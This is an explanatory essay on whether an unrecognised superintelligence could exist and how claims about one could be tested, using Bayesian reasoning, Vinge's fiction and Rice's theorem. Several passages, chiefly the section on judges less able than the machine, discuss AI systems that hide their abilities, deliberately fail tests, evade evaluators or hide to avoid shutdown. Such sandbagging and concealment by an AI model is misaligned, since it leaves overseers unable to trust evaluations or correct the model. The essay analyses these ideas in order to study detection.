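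While spending is still growing, the timing of each speed-up would help show whether AI is accelerating its own progress. If it is, a company's research should accelerate soon after its staff start using a better model, and not only when new chips arrive. Anthropic's pace would also have to rise again, from about twice the old rate to three or four times. A few more years at twice the old rate would be remarkable progress, but would suggest a one-off gain.

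An experiment could separate the causes more directly. A company could give similar research projects the same people and the same number of chips, randomly assign each project either its newest model or one from a year earlier, and compare the improvements they find. It would have to judge finished results, since lines of code and researchers' impressions have both proved misleading. The experiment could slow the company's research, because half the projects would go without its newest model.

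Companies already have some of the other evidence. The material METR saw at Anthropic but could not publish included estimates of algorithmic progress, the part of AI improvement that does not come from using more chips.

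## Why claims of an unnoticed superintelligence are hard to test

In Vernor Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, people miss a singularity because they are inside "bobbles", spheres in which time stands still. When they come out, some time after 2250, the Earth's cities are empty and in ruins. The last people to enter bobbles brought the newest technology, so the survivors can piece together some of the final years. Brand summarises that inventions that had once taken years were taking months and then days, and then the record stopped. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), a blog essay on the novel, gives an example of the pace. Early in the twenty-third century, one slightly superhuman group was distilling antimatter from the Sun and building a time machine, and two years later a slightly more intelligent group found such projects boring.

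The survivors cannot agree on what happened. Some think humanity became something greater and left, while others suspect an alien attack. In the blog essay's interpretation, Vinge favours transcendence, though he never says so outright. According to the SF Encyclopedia, too, the novel only implies a singularity.

A record of invention that speeds up and then stops is consistent with destruction as well as transcendence, because a civilisation that invents faster and faster develops better weapons as well as better minds. One character has explored the galaxy for thousands of years and found two other civilisations that vanished in much the same way. The similarity doesn't show which happened, since intelligent species could die in similar ways as easily as they could transcend in similar ways. Bones or bomb craters might have settled the question, but the survivors are investigating tens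 of millions of years too late to find them.

Anyone who suspects that an unnoticed superintelligence exists in 2026 has no obvious sign that something happened, such as everybody having disappeared. They also face four difficulties: people keep changing what "superintelligence" means, a defender can adjust the hypothesis until it predicts nothing unusual, old evidence decays, and the people judging may be less capable than the thing they are judging.

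### A definition that moves

Even Vinge's definition changed. In 1993 he required only greater-than-human intelligence, and said that people closely connected to computers could reach it. By 2007 he described creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". A scientist who gets top marks in any intelligence test with a computer's help might meet the earlier definition, but would not meet the later one if they still wrote mediocre music. Anyone who can choose the definition after seeing the facts can therefore reach either verdict. Altman was able to place the singularity in the past, the present and the future within eighteen months partly because he never fixed a definition.

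In *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019), Lara, Lizcano and colleagues tried to replace such opinions with a measurement. They listed nine abilities, including learning, creativity and the initiative to find interesting problems. They also listed seven achievements of AI, such as Deep Blue's victory at chess and a 1996 computer proof of an open problem in algebra. They judged how strongly each achievement supported each ability, then combined the judgements for each ability using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. An ability with no supporting evidence stayed at 50%. The nine results averaged 83%, which they took to be the probability that general AI will come.

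The average is correct, but other definitions would give very different answers from the same nine figures. If a singularity requires all nine abilities, and they are independent, the figures multiply to about 14%. If any one ability is enough, the answer is almost 100%. The figures were also personal judgements. For example, victory in the television quiz *Jeopardy!* raised the figure for resolving ambiguous language from 50% to 60%, but someone else could reasonably have chosen 52% or 80%. Bayes' rule keeps such judgements consistent with one another but cannot make them objective.

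Lara and colleagues also made visibility one of the conditions for a singularity, because they thought nobody could keep general AI secret. Their definition makes an unnoticed singularity impossible, much as Jacobs argued that an unrecognised end of the world is not an end. But the definition only changes what people may call the event, and a machine that secretly outthought everyone would be just as important under another name.

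The best way to make such claims testable is to say in advance what would count as superintelligence and by when it should appear. Vinge's 1993 forecast did this fairly well by setting a limit of 2030, but people could still disagree in 2031 about whether a particular machine was more intelligent than a person.

### A hypothesis that predicts nothing unusual

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they predict the same observations, so no observation can favour either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a simple example of evidence that cannot decide between two possibilities. If we know only that someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, we can rule out six oranges, but we can't tell whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

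A claim that a hidden superintelligence exists can be tested as long as there is somewhere to look, just as looking in a shopping bag can show which of two equally priced purchases someone made. The claim becomes untestable only when its defender adds that the machine would foresee and defeat every search.

Bayes' rule shows what this addition does. Let H be the hypothesis that a hidden superintelligence exists, and let E be the result that a search finds no trace of one. Write P(E | H) for the probability of E if H is true. Then

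P(H | E) = P(E | H)P(H) / [P(E | H)P(H) + P(E | not H)P(not H)]

Suppose the probability of H is 1 in 1,000 before the search, and that the search never gives a false alarm, so P(E | not H) is 1. If H predicts no trace, P(E | H) is also 1, and the formula gives

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999) = 0.001

The search has changed nothing. If a superintelligence had a 50% chance of showing a trace, the formula gives

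0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.999) ≈ 0.0005

and the probability has halved. A search that was more likely to succeed would lower it much further.

| Chance that the search would find a trace if H is true | Probability of H after finding none |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2% | 1 in 1,020 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,999 |
| 90% | 1 in 9,991 |
| 99% | 1 in 99,901 |

A sudden runaway belongs near the bottom of the table. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that if networks were widespread enough, "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". People would hardly need to search for such an event, so an ordinary week is strong evidence that it has not happened.

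If a superintelligence could hide perfectly, searching for it would not bring people closer to agreement about whether it exists. Someone who starts by putting the chance at 1 in 1,000 and someone who starts at 1 in 2 would still hold those views after any number of empty searches. If each search instead had an independent 50% chance of finding a trace of an existing superintelligence, ten empty searches would lower the first person's estimate to about one in a million and the second's to 1 in 1,025. Real searches are seldom independent, though, because one good hiding place can make them all fail.

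By the same rule, if finding a trace would make H more probable, finding none must make it less probable, at least slightly. Someone who treats a strange data packet as a sign of a hidden machine therefore has to count the absence of such packets as evidence against one. Someone who believes the machine hides perfectly doesn't have to do this, but can't use strange packets as evidence either.

Even an apparent trace of a superintelligence would be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a search has a 50% chance of detecting a superintelligence if one exists and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm if none does. An alarm would then raise the probability that one exists from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 21. Astronomers searching for Dyson spheres had trouble with false alarms when background galaxies produced some of their best candidates.

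### The price of an excuse

A defender can explain an empty search by saying that the machine was hiding, but this makes the hypothesis more specific and therefore less probable. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an unrecognised superintelligence of any kind exists, and a 1 in 10 chance that such a machine would leave no trace. The probability that a traceless superintelligence exists is then 1 in 10,000 before anybody looks. If its secrecy also requires a company's staff to keep quiet, and there is an even chance that they would, the probability falls to 1 in 20,000.

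The defender cannot avoid this loss by adding the excuse after the search. If nine in ten superintelligences would have shown up, an empty search lowers the probability to 1 in 9,991, as the table shows. That is almost the same as the 1 in 10,000 for a superintelligence that hides perfectly, because an empty search rules out all the others.

Some excuses for the lack of evidence barely weaken the original hypothesis, because it already makes them likely. Many machines would have a reason to hide if people might switch them off, but trying to hide is much easier than leaving no trace. The excuse weakens the simulation hypothesis least, since anyone who controls everything that people observe could presumably hide easily. Observations would look the same whether or not we live in a simulation, so defenders of the hypothesis have to rely on an argument about how many simulations there are likely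 to be.

### Traces that disappear

Evidence can also be missing without anyone having hidden it. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer describes a common view that missing evidence counts against a hypothesis when researchers would strongly expect to find some if the hypothesis were true. In the sciences of the deep past, they usually don't expect to find any because so little survives. Scientists in these fields still argue from missing evidence, and Brewer thinks they are right to do so because the argument gives them a framework for investigating its other assumptions.

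Suppose, for example, that an industrial civilisation on Earth 100 million years ago had only a 2% chance of leaving something that geologists would have found by now. Their failure to find anything would then be only slight evidence against it, lowering its probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,020.

Brewer's approach suggests how to make the absence of evidence count for more. Someone who argues that there was no ancient industry because nobody has found ancient plastic has to ask how long plastic lasts in mud, whether anyone has sampled the right layers, and whether they would have recognised it. Researchers can study all of these questions, and the answers might raise the 2% to 50%. Schmidt and Frank began by working out which traces of industry would survive. These questions are worth investigating, but researchers still have to estimate how likely they were to find something before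 they have reason to believe that there was no such industry.

Decay is easier to account for than concealment. Plutonium-244 decays at the same rate whether or not anyone is looking for it, so scientists can calculate how much should remain. But a machine trying to hide might change its behaviour as soon as people learned to detect it.

Much more recent evidence can disappear too. If a company deletes the files of an AI model it no longer uses, nobody can test that model again. Historians in 2106 who want to know whether a system from 2026 was superintelligent may have its test scores and some of its writing, but no way to ask it new questions.

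### Judges less able than the machine

Suppose a colour-blind examiner who cannot tell red cards from green ones tests someone with normal sight. That person can pretend the cards look the same, and the examiner will never find out. If they swap places, the colour-blind person cannot convincingly pretend to see a difference, because they do not know which cards are which.

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) turns this imbalance into a theory of AI testing. A system can pass for its evaluator's equal if it can draw every distinction the evaluator draws and knows how the evaluator perceives things, but it will fail if the evaluator tests for a distinction it misses. Passing therefore sets only a lower limit on what the system can distinguish. No test of behaviour can expose a machine that exactly imitates a weaker one.

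Mahran also finds that treating a system's failures on tests as evidence of concealment would backfire. An evaluator that tested everything would accuse every system that was really weaker than itself and clear any stronger system posing as its equal.

This is a serious limit on any claim that a machine lacks an ability, but it applies in full only to perfect imitation. The theory assumes that a machine that can see the right distinctions can also work out which false answers to give, which may be difficult in practice. Several evaluators with different weaknesses can also notice more together than any one of them alone. For example, an examiner who confuses red with green could work with one who confuses blue with yellow. People can also examine more than behaviour. Mahran discusses experiments in which adding random noise to a model's internal settings exposed deliberate underperformance.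 The noise seems to disrupt the pretence, so the model does better when noise would normally make it do worse. But Mahran warns that no single evaluator may be sharp enough to test a system ahead of all others.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A stronger claim is that the theory of computation could keep people from recognising superintelligence. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) warn in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". They base this on Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem. In their wording, any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some machines have it and others do not.

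Their wording is too broad, because Rice's theorem covers only properties of what a program computes, meaning the output it gives for each input. For any non-trivial property of this kind, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has it. The theorem doesn't cover a property such as having exactly ten internal states, which is also a non-trivial property of a Turing machine but can be checked by counting.

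*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the example of adding one to a number. Infinitely many programs do this, some in very roundabout ways, and no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it does.

To see how the theorem would apply to superintelligence, suppose that superintelligence depends only on what a program computes, and that somebody has a perfect detector for it. Let S be a superintelligent program, and let P be any other program with a given input. Now write a program Q that does two things:

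1. It runs P on that input and throws away the result.
2. It then does exactly what S does.

If P eventually stops, Q then behaves like S, so the detector should return yes. If P runs forever, Q never reaches the second step or produces any output, so the detector should return no. The detector could therefore determine whether any program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program, so the perfect detector cannot exist.

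But testing one machine does not require a detector that works on every program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) points out that Rice's theorem does not imply that particular cases are undecidable. For example, anyone can see that a one-line program adds one to its input. Q is hard to classify only because its author built it around a hard question about P.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can prove things about restricted kinds of programs, such as train schedulers, but argue that these methods wouldn't work on a superintelligence because it would be too general and take in too much information about the world. They are probably right that nobody could prove from its code how such a machine would behave in every situation. But people seldom judge ability by that standard, and they recognize Garry Kasparov's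 skill at chess even though nobody has derived it from a description of his brain.

A time limit also makes a large difference, because Rice's theorem covers all possible inputs and lets programs run forever. An exam of 1,000 questions, with an hour for each, would take any machine at most 42 days. The examiners might choose poor questions, but the theorem would not prevent them from marking the answers.

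Fox's main objection is that intelligence may depend on speed. Two programs can give identical answers even if one takes a second and the other a billion years, and Rice's theorem doesn't distinguish between them. Fox imagines a version of ChatGPT that needs a year to answer any question, and doubts that people would find it as intelligent. The objection seems reasonable for superintelligence too. Bostrom denied that the scientific community was a superintelligence partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with it. If speed is part of the definition of superintelligence, the theorem doesn't apply directly.

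Fox's objection defeats the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, but their conclusion that no detector can work for all machines could still be true. Some properties that depend on how a program works are also undecidable, and without a formal definition of intelligence, nobody can say whether intelligence is one of them.

### Feats that anyone can check

A judge can recognise a superior mind without understanding how it works if the results are easier to check than to produce. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes some effort, but multiplying 83 by 97 to check the answer takes a few seconds. When a number is hundreds of digits long, finding its factors can be beyond any existing computer, yet a laptop could check them almost instantly. Similarly, a computer can check each step of a mathematical proof written for that purpose without being able to discover the proof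 itself.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that completing a task proves that a system has the ability to do it, while failing proves much less. Turing's halting problem has the same imbalance, because seeing a program stop settles whether it stops, but seeing it run for a year does not show whether it will stop later.

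A machine can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to its ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists several, including a refusal to do the task, a website's CAPTCHA, or an equipment failure. People can remove some of these obstacles by hand in a small test, but not in one with hundreds of tasks. Finding the most that a system can do is expensive, and tests that measure average performance may never reveal it.

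A high score can also mislead. The same work mentions medical tests in which a model scores better by always guessing, a habit that would make it worse at helping doctors. The score shows the model can answer those questions, but not that it can practise medicine. Similarly, factoring an enormous number would prove extraordinary ability in one field, but a superintelligence has to excel in virtually all of them.

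In some fields, answers can't be checked quickly. If a machine recommended a constitution for a new country, people might need a century to find out whether it was wise, and they would never see how the alternatives would have turned out. Superhuman judgement could therefore go unrecognised even if the machine was trying to display it. A machine that was hiding its abilities could also deliberately fail tests that are easy to check, and its failures would look the same as those of a less capable machine doing its best.

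### Versions of the claim and how to test them

The versions differ greatly in how testable they are. Where the last column contains "nothing", no observation could show whether that version is true or false if the stated condition holds.

| Version | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change is itself the singularity | Change keeps getting faster, with no special date | A long slowdown across most technologies |
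| World growth follows a curve towards infinity | Population or output grows ever faster as a definite date approaches | Growth slows before the date, as population growth did after 1968 |
| A superhuman mind sets off a sudden runaway | Superhuman intelligence by 2030, then enormous changes within days or months | No such mind by the end of 2030, failing software projects, or falling demand for faster computers |
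| Computers and networks gradually make people superhuman | People with the newest tools can do more and more that others cannot | Better tools stop adding to what people can do |
| Nobody can predict anything after superintelligence | Forecasts fail abruptly for events after its arrival | Those forecasts do about as well as others made equally far ahead |
| Growth in computing leads people to merge with machines | Machines pass for human by 2029, and human minds expand millions of times by about 2045 | Either date passes without the event |
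| The industrial revolution was the singularity | Growth and daily life broke with earlier patterns in the nineteenth century | Better historical data show a smooth curve, or earlier breaks that were just as sharp |
| People inside a new level of society cannot perceive it | Life seems ordinary at the time, and historians recognise the change later | People described the new level accurately while it was forming |
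| A small group goes beyond everyone else's view | A few people gain abilities that others barely notice | Outsiders can explain and repeat what the most advanced groups do |
| A gentle singularity has begun | Each new marvel soon seems routine, and capable robots may arrive in 2027 | Robots arrive much later, though Altman has named no decisive test |
| Companies and states are superintelligences | They greatly outperform the best individual in nearly every field | Individuals match or beat them at many tasks |
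| The internet is a single mind | The network benefits itself in ways that none of its owners want | Engineers can trace its behaviour to owners' decisions and ordinary faults |
| Today's AI is already superintelligent | It greatly exceeds the best people in virtually all fields | Competent people still do better at many ordinary tasks |
| A machine is hiding its abilities | Early slips, or unexplained use of computing time and money | Audits account for all of these; nothing, if it hides perfectly and never acts |
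| A company is hiding a superintelligence | Leaks, or discoveries that its known models could not have made | Independent inspectors with full access find no such model |
| AI research has begun to run away | Progress keeps accelerating after spending levels off | Progress slows when spending does |
| An earlier civilisation arose on Earth | Synthetic molecules or plutonium-244 in old rock | Well-preserved rock of the right age contains neither |
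| Superintelligences elsewhere take over their galaxies | Whole galaxies give off unusual amounts of waste heat | Sensitive searches of many galaxies find none |
| Superintelligences elsewhere turn inwards or become undetectable | Radio signals that stop, and few other traces | Astronomers find an old civilisation that is still expanding |
| People live in a simulation | Possibly small flaws, such as a grid pattern in the paths of cosmic rays | Nothing, if its makers can correct every flaw |
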